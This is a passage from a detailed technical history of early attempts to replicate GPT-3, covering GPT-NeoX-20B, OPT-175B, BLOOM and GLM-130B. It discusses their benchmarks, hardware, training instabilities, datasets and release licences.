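DaVinci scored higher than GPT-NeoX-20B on 14 of the 16 language tests for which Black and colleagues give both models' results. InfoQ (2022) described GPT-NeoX-20B's accuracy as roughly what one would get by interpolating between Curie and DaVinci. This holds for the first five tests in the table, where GPT-NeoX-20B scores between a quarter and a half of the way from Curie to DaVinci. Of these five, it does worst relative to DaVinci on trivia, which depends heavily on how many facts a model has stored.

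GPT-NeoX-20B was relatively good at arithmetic, which Black and colleagues suspect comes from the many equations in the Pile. They warn against treating this as a general ability to reason about numbers. Other researchers had found that GPT-J did better on sums that appeared more often in its training text. InfoQ reported that GPT-NeoX-20B beat the full GPT-3 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the lead means little because both models solved fewer than 2% of the problems in every category in Black and colleagues' zero-shot tests.

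These comparisons leave out the few-shot setting that had made GPT-3 famous, because EleutherAI could not afford to run those tests through OpenAI's paid API. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-NeoX-20B's accuracy on two-digit addition rose from 57.0% to 99.2%. Its average gain from examples across the language and knowledge tests was 6 percentage points, compared with 2 for FairSeq 13B, an open model from Meta. GPT-3 might have gained as much or more on the same tests.

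GPT-NeoX-20B beat FairSeq 13B, its nearest open competitor, on 22 of 32 evaluations and lost on four. EleutherAI had first announced that GPT-NeoX-20B did worse than FairSeq 13B on some standard tests. A bug in the code that merged the model's separately stored pieces had lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's scores, and EleutherAI members were still correcting the mistaken impression long afterwards.

EleutherAI also found that the scoring method can greatly change a model's results. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, testers usually check which answer letter the model assigns the highest probability. When EleutherAI compared the full text of the answers instead, accuracy rose by about as much as the difference it had found between models of 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The scores in the table are safer to compare because the group used the same software for every model. Its LAMBADA score for DaVinci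 is also within a percentage point of the 76.2% that OpenAI had published for GPT-3.

### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

Cottier treats GPT-NeoX as an unsuccessful attempt to replicate GPT-3 and concludes that EleutherAI was not capable of replicating it before February 2022. Charles Foster, who took part in the group's work, disagrees. He says that EleutherAI had the means, but that many members did not want to speed up the race to build more powerful AI. Foster helped write the Pile paper. He is not one of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper's 17 authors, but Black and colleagues thank him for work on their testing software.

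Some of the members' statements at the time support Foster. In a January 2021 announcement, Biderman spoke of having the resources "to train a GPT-3", and six months later the group believed its code was ready for 175 billion parameters. The finished cluster could have held a model of that size. Its 96 GPUs had 3.84 terabytes of memory in total, and training GPT-3 takes 2.8 terabytes, not counting working memory. That would have left about 11 gigabytes on each GPU for everything else, which is tight but perhaps workable.

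Time was the greater difficulty. A run of 325 to 424 days starting in November 2021 would have ended between late September 2022 and early January 2023 if nothing went wrong, and EleutherAI's much shorter run crashed repeatedly. Biderman told Cottier that the group was "quite compute-constrained" and could not test as much as it should have. While waiting for the cluster, Leahy wrote that the "hardware shortage is just brutal" and that everyone involved had a day job. Cottier is right that EleutherAI could not have replicated GPT-3 by February 2022 on the hardware CoreWeave delivered. Foster could still be right if CoreWeave would have provided several times as many GPUs on request. CoreWeave's original offer was for a model of GPT-3's scale, but neither retrospective records whether EleutherAI asked for a larger cluster.

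There is less evidence about the members' motives. They certainly worried about where AI was heading and described safety research as central to their work. Black and colleagues discussed the danger of speeding up AI development and decided that releasing GPT-NeoX-20B would add little to it, partly because the leading companies already had stronger models. They stressed that this argument depended on the circumstances of the release. Several companies had matched GPT-3 by early 2022, so much the same argument would have applied to a 175-billion-parameter model, though members who reasoned this way might well have hesitated over a larger model. Both retrospectives attribute the delays to the GPU shortage, and neither mentions a decision to stay small for safety. Foster may be describing a reluctance that many members felt but, because of the shortage, never had to act on.

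In hindsight, EleutherAI could have matched GPT-3 by training on more text, without adding parameters. In March 2022, two months after the run ended, DeepMind published its Chinchilla paper, which showed that developers had been training overly large models on too little text. Using DeepMind's formula, Cottier calculates that a 15-billion-parameter model could equal GPT-3 if trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens, two and a half times as much text as EleutherAI used. At the effective speed of EleutherAI's run, the cluster could have done this training in about 141 days, although the group would have needed more text or four passes through the Pile.

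EleutherAI made no such attempt after the release. Leahy left to found Conjecture, an AI safety company, and Gao and Wang joined OpenAI. The second retrospective describes a long lull in which members wondered whether the group was finished. Leahy and Biderman both concluded that a loose group of volunteers could not keep such work going, because it was hard to get people to do boring tasks without pay and the skills they learned could earn them hundreds of thousands of dollars a year elsewhere. By the end of 2022, other organisations had released models as large as GPT-3, and EleutherAI turned to studying how language models work.

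## Meta's OPT-175B

Meta had the hardware that EleutherAI lacked. In late 2021, a core team of five Meta engineers trained OPT-175B on 992 A100 GPUs, ten times as many as EleutherAI had used, each with twice the memory. Meta published the model in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. It was the largest of the Open Pre-trained Transformers (OPT), a family of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) wrote that they aimed to replicate "the performance and sizes of the GPT-3 class of models", an aim that no earlier developer of a model this large had declared.

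Meta's team formed in about September 2021, more than 15 months into the 23 months between the GPT-3 paper and the release of OPT-175B. The team finished training the model on 6 January 2022, then spent four more months testing it and preparing the release.

Meta also published its training code and a 114-page logbook in which the on-call engineers recorded what went wrong and what they tried. The team was apparently the first to release the log of its experiments with a large language model, according to *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022), the unofficial minutes of a machine-learning workshop held in December 2022. Susan Zhang, one of the project's leaders, described the run at that workshop and again at a Stanford seminar in March 2023, which *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77* (Fu, 2023) announced.

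### What Meta copied from GPT-3

Meta took the shape of the network directly from OpenAI's paper, along with most of the training settings.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 96 | 96 |
| Width of each layer | 12,288 | 12,288 |
| Attention heads per layer | 96 | 96 |
| Longest input | 2,048 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Training length | 300 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00006 | 0.00012, lowered during the run |
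| Batch size | 32,000 tokens, rising to 3.2 million | 2 million tokens throughout |

Zhang and her colleagues had first tried to use their own laboratory's settings. They had the GPUs for three months and expected a full run to take 33 days, which left about two months for preparation. In October 2021 they made about ten false starts. They found a bug in the code that split layers across GPUs, and stray escape characters in the training text. The model had been lowering its error partly by learning to predict those characters.

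The first serious attempt at a full run, run 11, began in early November. Its learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, started at five times OpenAI's, and training became unstable within a few hundred steps. The engineers cut the rate and replaced GELU, the function applied inside each layer, with the simpler ReLU. Training continued, but they could not tell whether the model was learning anything. With the end of the year approaching, they started again with run 12 and followed GPT-3 and Nvidia's Megatron code as closely as they could. Zhang and colleagues write that they did this partly to reduce the risk of instability. OpenAI's published settings were useful to Meta even though it had its own experts and a large cluster.

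The training text was different because OpenAI had not released its own. Meta assembled about 180 billion tokens, mostly English, from three existing collections:

- books, stories and news articles, mainly from the data for RoBERTa, Meta's 2019 language model, with the news extended to September 2021
- eight parts of EleutherAI's Pile, including web pages, Wikipedia, patents, film subtitles and mathematics problems
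- Reddit discussions, from which Meta kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread

For GPT-3, OpenAI had used Reddit links to find good web pages, whereas Meta trained on what Reddit users wrote to one another. Meta left out the rest of the Pile, in some cases because those parts caused sudden jumps in the gradients of a 1.3-billion-parameter test model. It also removed near-duplicates, defined as documents that overlapped by at least 95% on a standard measure. Meta found the Pile "particularly full" of them, and EleutherAI had trained on it without removing any.

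The run covered 300 billion tokens, so the model saw the average document about 1.7 times. GPT-3's sources held nearly 500 billion tokens. When an audience member at Stanford asked Zhang what she would change, she said she would want much more data.

### Running 992 GPUs

The engineers split each layer across eight GPUs and used Fully Sharded Data Parallel, Meta's version of ZeRO, across the cluster, so they didn't need pipeline parallelism. They kept the optimiser state in 32-bit precision but the weights in fp16, a 16-bit format with a narrow range.

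Each GPU reached up to 147 TFLOP/s, or 47% of its theoretical peak. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) described this as about 17% faster than Nvidia's researchers had reported on similar hardware. It is only 5% faster than the 140 TFLOP/s that Narayanan and colleagues had assumed when they estimated how long training GPT-3 on A100s would take.

Hardware failed often during training. The run needed 124 machines at a time, each with eight GPUs, and over two months Meta took more than 100 machines out of service. The engineers had to restart training by hand at least 35 times. Each time, they paused the run, tested the machines, isolated the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint.

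Zhang and colleagues estimate that the software restarted the run automatically at least 70 more times. They inferred this from the difference between the number of machines removed and the number of manual restarts, so it is less certain than those two counts. Together, the manual and automatic restarts come to nearly two a day.

In her Stanford talk, Zhang described the first 15 or so restarts of run 12. Most were due to system faults, such as lost GPUs, errors in Nvidia's software, and jobs that froze without explanation. The team learned to keep a few machines in reserve. This may be why *OPT-175B*, an online reference page about the model, gives the cluster's size as either 992 or 1,024 GPUs. The difference of 32 GPUs would be four spare machines.

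### How the engineers handled a loss divergence

The other recurring problem was loss divergence, in which the model's prediction error (its loss) climbs sharply and does not recover on its own. Meta's choice of fp16 gave the engineers an early warning. Many gradients are too small for this format, which rounds a value such as 0.00000001 to zero. The software therefore multiplies the loss by a scale factor before computing the gradients, which enlarges them all, and divides them by the same factor afterwards. If a gradient becomes too large for fp16, the software skips the update and lowers the factor. After a stretch without overflows, it raises the factor again.

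Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, the scaling factor tended to fall towards zero, and the activations, the numbers coming out of the model's last layer, tended to grow sharply in overall size. The software normally enlarges the gradients, but a factor below 1 means that it is shrinking them to make them fit.

The engineers then stopped the run and looked for an earlier checkpoint at which the scale factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations had shrunk for a while instead of growing without limit. They restarted from that checkpoint with a lower learning rate, so that each update would change the weights less. The cluster had to repeat all the steps since the checkpoint. If the loss diverged again, the engineers did the same with an even lower rate.

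By Zhang's account, the later restarts involved a lot of trial and error. At the 42nd restart, the team lowered the learning rate from 0.00009 to OpenAI's 0.00006. They then lowered it to 0.000054 and 0.00004, raised it back to 0.00006, and lowered it again to 0.000045 and 0.00003. Earlier in the run, the engineers had also reduced the gradient clipping limit, the overall size above which a gradient is scaled down, from 1.0 to 0.3. Resetting the scale factor let the run recover from some divergences but not others. A newer version of Megatron helped control the activations and made training faster.

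One experiment went badly wrong. The engineers wanted to see whether the optimiser, Adam, was to blame, and tried to replace it in the middle of the run with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler method. Adam multiplies the learning rate by

m / (√v + ε)

to get the change in each weight. Here m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is normally a tiny constant. The engineers tried to imitate SGD by setting ε to 100, which makes the denominator almost constant, and raising the learning rate a hundredfold to compensate. They also meant to turn off the averaging in m, but discovered several restarts later that it had stayed on, which made the results worthless. They then tried real SGD. The model soon stopped improving, possibly because the learning rate was too low, and they went back to Adam.

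Several of the same engineers later argued that Adam probably caused such failures. In *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023) studied four other Meta models, with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters. Their theory is that Adam works well as long as a weight's gradients at successive steps are nearly independent. When the gradients become correlated, Adam can make large updates that are almost unrelated to the direction that would reduce the loss. The largest model had prominent spikes in its loss, the 65-billion-parameter model had moderate ones, and the two smaller models never diverged explosively.

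This theory fits what happened to OPT-175B, but Molybog and colleagues did not analyse that run. Most of the spikes in their largest model also went away within about a dozen steps without intervention, unlike the divergences that Meta's engineers had to repair. Molybog and colleagues acknowledge that testing the theory would require comparable runs with another optimiser, such as SGD. Meta's improvised switch of optimiser in 2021 was too flawed to serve as that test.

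Using fp16 may have made matters worse. Teague's minutes describe the failure to use bfloat16 as an oversight. Bfloat16's wider range would have made overflow much less likely, though it would not have corrected updates that pointed in the wrong direction.

### Why a 25-day run took two months

By the 6ND rule, OPT-175B needed the same 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP as GPT-3. At the best speed Meta reported, the run should have taken

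3.15 × 10²³ / (992 × 147 × 10¹²) = 2.16 million seconds,

or 25 days. The reference page *OPT-175B* dates the start of training to 5 November 2021 and the end to 6 January 2022, which is 63 days counting both. Zhang's own figure is 56 days. The extra week was probably run 11, since 56 days before 6 January is 11 November, about when run 12 began.

Some of the difference between 25 and 56 days comes from how Meta counted operations. The team had planned for 33 days without interruptions. The calculation also gives 33 days if the GPUs repeated the forward pass, as EleutherAI's did, and so performed 8ND operations instead of 6ND. That would total 4.2 × 10²³ operations, close to the 4.3 × 10²³ that *OPT-175B* cites from Meta's last progress update. The figure of 147 TFLOP/s therefore seems to include the repeated work, which accounts for about eight days of the difference.

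The remaining 23 days went to failed machines, frozen jobs, steps repeated after a divergence, and experiments such as the switch to SGD. Zhang and colleagues do not report how long each took. Slower training may also have added some of the time, because 147 TFLOP/s was the best speed, not an average. If hardware restarts had caused the whole delay, each would have accounted for about five hours.

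The cluster thus spent about 59% of the 56 days, or 52% of the full 63 days, on work that counted towards the finished model. Zhang and colleagues estimate the carbon emissions from developing OPT-175B at 75 tonnes, about a seventh of an outside estimate for GPT-3. Their figure roughly doubles if it includes downtime, experiments and the smaller models.

Run 12 lasted 143,000 steps. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for a total of 300 billion tokens, so Meta completed its planned training despite the interruptions.

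### How Meta rated the result

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on 16 standard language tasks with OpenAI's prompts and compared its accuracy with the scores in the GPT-3 paper. In the zero-shot setting, they found the two models roughly equal on ten tasks and OPT worse on three, but they name only two of the three, ARC Challenge (science questions) and MultiRC (a reading test). The count of three may be a mistake, because they also describe results on three other tasks as erratic and OPT as better on one more, which would make 17 tasks.

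The erratic results came from small tests. CB, for example, has only 56 questions, so one answer changes the score by almost two percentage points. WIC, the test on which OPT did better, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and Zhang and colleagues thought OpenAI's scores on it looked questionable. On MultiRC, they could not reproduce OpenAI's published result even when they ran GPT-3 through the API. This suggests that OpenAI had scored the test differently, so OPT's low score there is weak evidence that it was the worse model. They left WIC and MultiRC out of their averages, and OPT's zero-shot average on the other 14 tests was close to GPT-3's.

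The few-shot results are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues write in the text of their paper that OPT and GPT-3 perform similarly on average when given examples, but in the caption to the chart of those averages they write that OPT "lags behind" GPT-3. This comparison matters most for a replication because few-shot learning was GPT-3's main selling point. Cottier first counted OPT-175B as a successful replication but later wrote that he probably should not have.

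Some differences between the models probably come from the Reddit text. OPT-175B was better than GPT-3 at recognising racist and sexist statements. With examples in the prompt and three possible answers, it scored 0.81 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for GPT-3. But it was also more likely to produce toxic text and scored slightly worse on a test of stereotypes. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to recognise and write abuse from unmoderated discussions. They add that OpenAI's API may have had safety controls that the original GPT-3 lacked, in which case the comparison partly reflects those controls.

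The same text may have helped in conversation. On ConvAI2, a test in which the model has to keep up a persona, OPT-175B nearly matched BlenderBot 1, a Meta chatbot trained for such tasks. This surprised Zhang and colleagues, so they checked whether the test had leaked into the training data. They did not find its first conversation there, and the model did equally well on an unpublished part of the test.

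OPT-175B was poor at following direct instructions and tended instead to continue the text as a dialogue that began with the instruction. It also repeated itself and could get stuck in loops. Zhang and colleagues thought the technology was not ready for commercial use.

### Who could get the weights

Meta shared the OPT-175B weights under a non-commercial licence, and only with applicants it approved from universities, government, civil society and industry research laboratories. According to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022), more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had applied by 26 July 2022, and Meta had approved 668 entities in 49 countries.

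## BigScience's BLOOM

In July 2022, two months after Meta began sharing OPT-175B with approved applicants, a research collaboration named BigScience released BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that anyone could download. BigScience trained it on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, using a public grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a French state supercomputer near Paris. Like EleutherAI, BigScience did not pay for its hardware, but it had four times as many GPUs, each with twice the memory.

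### The grant and the participants

Thomas Wolf, who co-founded the AI model and dataset host Hugging Face, conceived the project, according to the company's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. Work began after the French agency GENCI granted time on its Jean Zay supercomputer, which IDRIS, a national computing centre, runs. Hugging Face's release announcement, *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model*, valued the grant at about €3 million. That is plausible because the final run used 1.08 million GPU-hours, which would have cost $3.1 million at the cloud price Cottier used for EleutherAI's run.

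*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 1,200 people registered for BigScience and that hundreds contributed directly to the model, the data or the tools. Participants came from linguistics, law, philosophy and anthropology as well as computer science, and split into 30 working groups. They represented 38 countries according to the paper, though Hugging Face claimed more than 70 in its announcement.

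A much smaller group trained the model. Hugging Face assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to the training and paid for all the infrastructure except the supercomputer time. Engineers at Microsoft and Nvidia helped BigScience use their training software, DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM, and the Microsoft team spent many weeks on it. BigScience therefore had salaried staff to do the tedious work that EleutherAI's leaders had struggled to get volunteers to do.

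### From grant to release

GENCI probably awarded the grant in early 2021, since the grant has a 2021 reference number and BigScience dates the project from May 2021 in its model card.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper to start of workshop | 28 May 2020 to May 2021 | 12 months |
| Organisation, data, design and trial runs | May 2021 to 11 March 2022 | 10 months |
| Final training run | 11 March to 6 July 2022 | 117 days |
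| Preparing the release | 6 to 12 July 2022 | 6 days |

The preparatory jobs overlapped, so nobody can divide the ten months neatly among them. Files in BigScience's *tr8-104B-logs* (2021) show that a large trial run was under way by late September 2021. The data team was still working then or later, since it used version 21.09 of a web collection, and that number apparently refers to September 2021. In January 2022 a Microsoft engineer was writing software that the final run needed.

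Carbon emissions give a rough idea of how much computing the experiments took. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues estimate that the final run caused about 37% of the emissions from all of BigScience's computing on Jean Zay. Trial runs, evaluation and other work caused the rest.

Meta had divided its time very differently, with only about two months of preparation but four between the end of training and the release.

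### ROOTS

*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) documents BigScience's training text, ROOTS, which combines 498 datasets and totals 1.61 terabytes. BigScience wanted people who knew each language to choose the sources, whereas OpenAI had selected web pages with a classifier and Reddit votes.

The organisers started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and invited fluent speakers to join. They then broadened Swahili to cover the Niger-Congo languages, and Hindi and Urdu to cover the Indic languages. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to select its sources and guide the processing.

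Participants found 252 sources, many of them at hackathons run with groups such as Masakhane and Machine Learning Tokyo. They also listed hundreds of individual websites, and engineers extracted usable text for 539 of these sites from Common Crawl. BigScience asked for permission to use some sources, including the newspaper *Le Monde*.

Hand-picked sources did not supply enough text for a model this large, so BigScience took 38% of ROOTS from OSCAR, a filtered version of Common Crawl, and added computer code from GitHub. The data team then removed spam and other text not written by people for people. Fluent speakers set the filter's thresholds for each language, and team members checked each source by hand. The team also removed near-duplicates and deleted personal details such as social security numbers from the OSCAR text.

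ROOTS covers 46 languages very unevenly. By size, it is 30% English, 16% simplified Chinese, 13% French, 11% Spanish and 11% code. According to BigScience's *tr11 176B ML*, the engineers' notes on the final run, 22 languages of sub-Saharan Africa together made up 0.035% of the training text. One of these, Chitumbuka, has 170 kilobytes in ROOTS, about as much text as a novella.

ROOTS is also less open than BLOOM. Because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original owners, BigScience could redistribute only 223 of the 498 datasets. It invited researchers to apply for access to the rest.

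### A model to fit a million GPU-hours

BigScience had 52 of Jean Zay's servers for 18 weeks. Each server held eight A100 GPUs of 80 gigabytes, and the team kept four servers as spares. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain how they chose a model to fit this allotment. Their budget was

384 GPUs × 18 weeks × 168 hours = 1,161,216 GPU-hours.

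BigScience expected each GPU to perform 150 trillion operations per second. Of these, 100 trillion would count towards the 6ND total, and most of the rest would go to repeating the forward pass. The operations that counted would add up to 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, but BigScience planned on 3.9 × 10²³ to allow for breakdowns, which was still 23% more than GPT-3 used.

The group fitted its own scaling law to small English models, following Kaplan and colleagues' approach. For this budget, the law predicted that the optimal model would have 392 billion parameters and be trained on only 165 billion tokens. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues treated that parameter count as an upper limit. They wanted to train on 300 to 400 billion tokens so that the rarer languages would get enough training. With the compute fixed, the 6ND rule left room for 160 to 200 billion parameters. BLOOM ended up close to GPT-3's size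 because of this calculation, not because the group was copying GPT-3.

To choose BLOOM's depth and width, BigScience used a published theory that puts the ideal depth of a 175-billion-parameter model at 80 layers, compared with GPT-3's 96. The group timed 20 configurations on the actual hardware and chose one with 70 layers, each 14,336 units wide. It was shallower than the theoretical ideal but trained 3% faster than an 82-layer alternative.

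Other choices came from experiments on models with 1.3 billion parameters. The scores below are average zero-shot accuracy (%) over 27 English tasks, on which random guessing gets 33.3%. Training text and length differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Change | Before | After | In BLOOM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALiBi in place of GPT-3's learned position embeddings | 41.71 | 43.70 | Yes |
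| SwiGLU in place of GELU inside each layer | 42.79 | 42.95 | No |
| Extra normalisation after the embedding layer | 43.46 | 42.24 | Yes |
| Thirteen languages in place of English only | 41.72 | 38.55 | Yes, with 46 |

ALiBi, which handles word order by weakening the attention between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them, was the clearest improvement. The group rejected SwiGLU because it seemed slow, then found that the slowness came mainly from a layer width that the GPUs could not divide evenly. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues recommend SwiGLU for later models.

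They also found that the choice of training text could matter more than model size. A 13-billion-parameter trial model, trained for 300 billion tokens on OSCAR's English text, scored 47.09, while OpenAI's Curie, which they took to be about half as large, scored 49.28. They blamed the quality of OSCAR's English. ROOTS drew on a later version of OSCAR, which they considered better.

DeepMind's Chinchilla paper appeared shortly after the final training run began. Its formula implies that BigScience should have trained a 50-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues doubt that they could have done so even if they had known this earlier, because ROOTS holds only about a third as much text and good multilingual data was scarce.

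### The 104-billion-parameter trial

BigScience practiced by training a model of 104 billion parameters on Jean Zay's older V100 GPUs. BigScience's *Research workshop on large language models* gives the purpose as "to learn how to deal with training instabilities". According to BigScience's *tr8 104B wide*, the engineers made the layers unusually wide, with a ratio of width to number of layers of 512, when 150 to 200 was normal.

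As expected, training was unstable. The loss kept diverging over several months of attempts, and the engineers changed the model so often that their specification went out of date. Different optimiser settings, weight decay and gradient clipping did not make the run stable. Hugging Face later called the trial "a complete failure", though the rehearsal taught the engineers three things they used in BLOOM.

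One was to start training with smaller random weights. Until the team found that the software's default spread of 0.02 was far too large, the run could not get past its first few thousand steps. For BLOOM, the engineers borrowed a formula from the Megatron-Turing NLG paper:

√(1 / (3 × 14,336)) = 0.0048.

Another was the number format. The V100s did not support bfloat16, so the trial used fp16, which cannot hold values above about 65,500 and so overflows when multiplying 260 by 260. By January 2022 the team knew that the final run would use A100s, which support bfloat16, and Olatunji Ruwase of Microsoft wrote an optimiser for that format. It kept a 32-bit copy of the weights, which DeepMind had left out for Gopher, and added up gradients in 32-bit precision. The engineers also needed a pre-release version of PyTorch, the underlying software library, because the current version could not send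 bfloat16 numbers between GPUs.

The remaining remedy was the extra normalisation in the table, with which BigScience rescaled the tokens' embeddings before the first full layer. This made the 104-billion-parameter model much more stable, but in the small experiments it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, about an eighth of the margin over random guessing.

BigScience may have accepted that drawback unnecessarily. It had tested the normalisation only in fp16, and Le Scao, Fan and colleagues concede that bfloat16 might have removed the need for it. They credit bfloat16 with solving the instability. The final run was smooth, but BLOOM also had smaller starting weights and a more ordinary shape than the trial model, and the team never tested these changes separately at full size. Meta trained OPT-175B in fp16 with GPT-3's shape, though it had to restart the run many times.

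### The final run

Training began on 11 March 2022. Each copy of the model occupied 48 GPUs, with the layers divided into twelve pipeline stages and each stage split across four GPUs. Eight copies ran in parallel.

The multilingual vocabulary complicated this division. BLOOM's tokeniser has about 250,000 entries, to avoid splitting words in other alphabets into many fragments. Its embedding table takes 7.2 gigabytes, compared with 4.9 for an ordinary layer, so the GPUs at either end of the pipeline would have held far more than the rest. The engineers therefore counted the table as a layer at both ends, which made 72 layers, or six per stage.

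The team had planned to start with batches of 16 text sequences, as OpenAI had. Each of the eight copies of the model would have received two sequences and processed them together, leaving eleven of its twelve stages idle at any time. In this setup, the GPUs each ran at only 8 TFLOP/s. The team instead started with batches of 192 sequences, fed to each copy one at a time, and reached 73 TFLOP/s. At the full batch size of 2,048 sequences, or 4.2 million tokens, the speed was about 150 TFLOP/s.

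One or two GPUs failed each week, and a spare server took over automatically. A software bug and full disks caused stoppages of five to ten hours. The loss spiked once and recovered by itself. BigScience's engineers had to step in far less often than Meta's.

The total in BigScience (2022), the model card, is 366 billion tokens, so

C = 6 × 176 billion × 366 billion = 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP,

almost exactly what the team had planned. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues give 1,082,990 hours of computing. Divided among 384 GPUs, that comes to 117 days, which matches the dates of the run, although they round the length to 3.5 months. The GPUs averaged 99 TFLOP/s of useful work over the whole period, breakdowns included. Meta's averaged 66 over its 56 days.

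Published accounts differ on how much text BLOOM saw twice. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues report 341 billion tokens of fresh text and 25 billion of repeated text, which they added because of the Chinchilla findings. But according to a log entry in the engineers' notes, the first pass ended at 325 billion tokens, on 28 June, which would make the repeated part 41 billion. At the logged speed, 41 billion tokens would have taken nearly 12 days and 25 billion about seven, and the run ended a week or so after 28 June. The date therefore fits 341 billion tokens better, and the first pass had probably ended some days earlier. Either way, about nine-tenths of the tokens were fresh text.

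### What the languages cost in English

BigScience set out to publish a multilingual model that performed about as well as other recent ones. Its engineers decided against copying an existing architecture exactly because they thought tested improvements could give a much better model. They kept GPT-3's input length, peak learning rate and weight decay, but changed the model's shape, the handling of word order, the vocabulary and the data, and used full attention in every layer. Hugging Face summed up the result as "GPT3 w/ extras". BLOOM passes Cottier's compute threshold but does not meet his definition of a replication, which requires an identical architecture.

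The choice of languages probably explains more of the difference between the two models than the architecture does. Only about 110 billion of BLOOM's training tokens were English. In the small experiments, training on thirteen languages lowered the English score by 3.2 points, which is nearly 40% of the English-only model's margin over random guessing.

Training on many languages may well have reduced English performance less at BLOOM's full size than in smaller models. When BigScience trained multilingual models of various sizes up to about 6 billion parameters, the smallest ones got worse at Malayalam, Odia and Telugu towards the end of training, while the largest kept improving in every language. Measuring the effect on BLOOM itself would have required training a second 176-billion-parameter model on English alone, and nobody had the computing time.

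Le Scao, Fan and colleagues compared BLOOM with OPT-175B instead. On a set of English language-understanding tasks, BLOOM generally did worse than OPT when the prompt contained no examples, and as well or better when it contained one. They took this as a sign that training on other languages had not hurt BLOOM's performance in English. The evidence is weak, because both models' average scores were close to chance on most of these tasks. On an independent English benchmark, BLOOM performed about as well as the original GPT-3 and worse than OPT.

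In return, BLOOM could do things that OPT could not do well, such as summarising text in Arabic or Vietnamese. It also translated competently between its larger languages. With one example in the prompt, it scored 45.0 for English to French on a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a human translation, compared with 42.0 for a small model built for translation. For English to Yoruba, BLOOM scored 2.6.

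### Release terms

noze's *BLOOM*, a page by a technology company, dates the release to 12 July 2022, 25 months after the GPT-3 paper. BigScience charged nothing and did not vet applicants. Users had to accept its Responsible AI License, which allows them to run and modify the model but forbids 13 kinds of use that BigScience considered harmful. The code came under an ordinary open-source licence.

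BigScience also published smaller versions, from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, for people without a cluster. The largest model's weights take up 329 gigabytes. The engineers calculated that a single GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory could still run it, very slowly, by reading the weights from a fast disk as needed.

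## Tsinghua's GLM-130B

On 4 August 2022, three weeks after BigScience released BLOOM, a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing announced GLM-130B, a 130-billion-parameter model for English and Chinese. The group had set out to build an open model at least as good as GPT-3 and reported that it had succeeded, 26 months after the GPT-3 paper. Zhipu.AI, a Chinese start-up where three of the researchers had been interns, supplied the GPUs. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, describe the design and the training run, along with a long list of things that went wrong. (Their lead author, Aohan Zeng, is not the Wei Zeng of the PanGu-α paper.)

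### From idea to sponsor

Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group came up with the idea for GLM-130B at a brainstorming meeting in December 2021, about 18 months after the GPT-3 paper. The group had already built WuDao, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.75 trillion parameters, but had extended it from a dense model with only 4.8 billion. Two students, Aohan Zeng and Xiao Liu, led the new work. At first they could not find an organisation willing to pay for such a large model and let them give it away.

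| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | The group starts the project and looks for GPUs |
| January 2022 | First trials on a small loan of GPUs; hardware fails often and training does not converge |
| February | Training runs much slower than the group had calculated; work on the text begins |
| March | Still short of GPUs, the group tries other clusters, including some with Chinese-made chips |
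| April | The group settles on 130 billion parameters; Zhipu.AI offers a cluster on 26 April |
| 6 May to 3 July | Final training run |
| 4 August | Announcement |
| 6 October | Paper |

Some of the early failures were ordinary bugs. In March, the group found that training did not resume properly from a checkpoint because the program that fed text to the model had not saved its place correctly. In April, a trial diverged after a week. The pipeline stages had used different random seeds, so the software was checking the model's predictions against the wrong text.

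The final run began ten days after Zhipu.AI's offer. An earlier offer might not have helped much, because the group's trials were still failing in April.

### A model sized for one server

Zhipu.AI provided 96 servers, each with eight 40-gigabyte A100s (768 GPUs in total), for 60 days. This would have cost $4.9 million at cloud prices, according to an early version of the project's GitHub page preserved in RUCKBReasoning's copy, *GLM-130B*. That is about $4.40 per GPU-hour. At the $2.90 Cottier uses, the total would be $3.2 million.

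The group wanted other people to be able to run the model on one such server, which has 320 gigabytes of GPU memory. At 2 bytes per parameter, 130 billion parameters take up 260 gigabytes, whereas GPT-3 would need 350 gigabytes and would not fit. The group kept GPT-3's layer width of 12,288 and reduced the number of layers from 96 to 70.

The number of layers also suited the cluster. Each copy of the model occupied 32 GPUs, with eight pipeline stages and each layer split across four GPUs. The group put nine layers in each stage except the first and last, which had eight to make room for the embedding table, for a total of 70. With 24 copies and 4,224 text sequences per batch, each copy received 176 sequences and processed them one at a time. By the formula for pipeline parallelism, the GPUs were busy for 176 / (176 + 8 − 1) of the time, or 96%.

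The model trained on 400 billion tokens, about half English and half Chinese. The 6ND rule gives

C = 6 × 130 billion × 400 billion = 3.12 × 10²³ FLOP,

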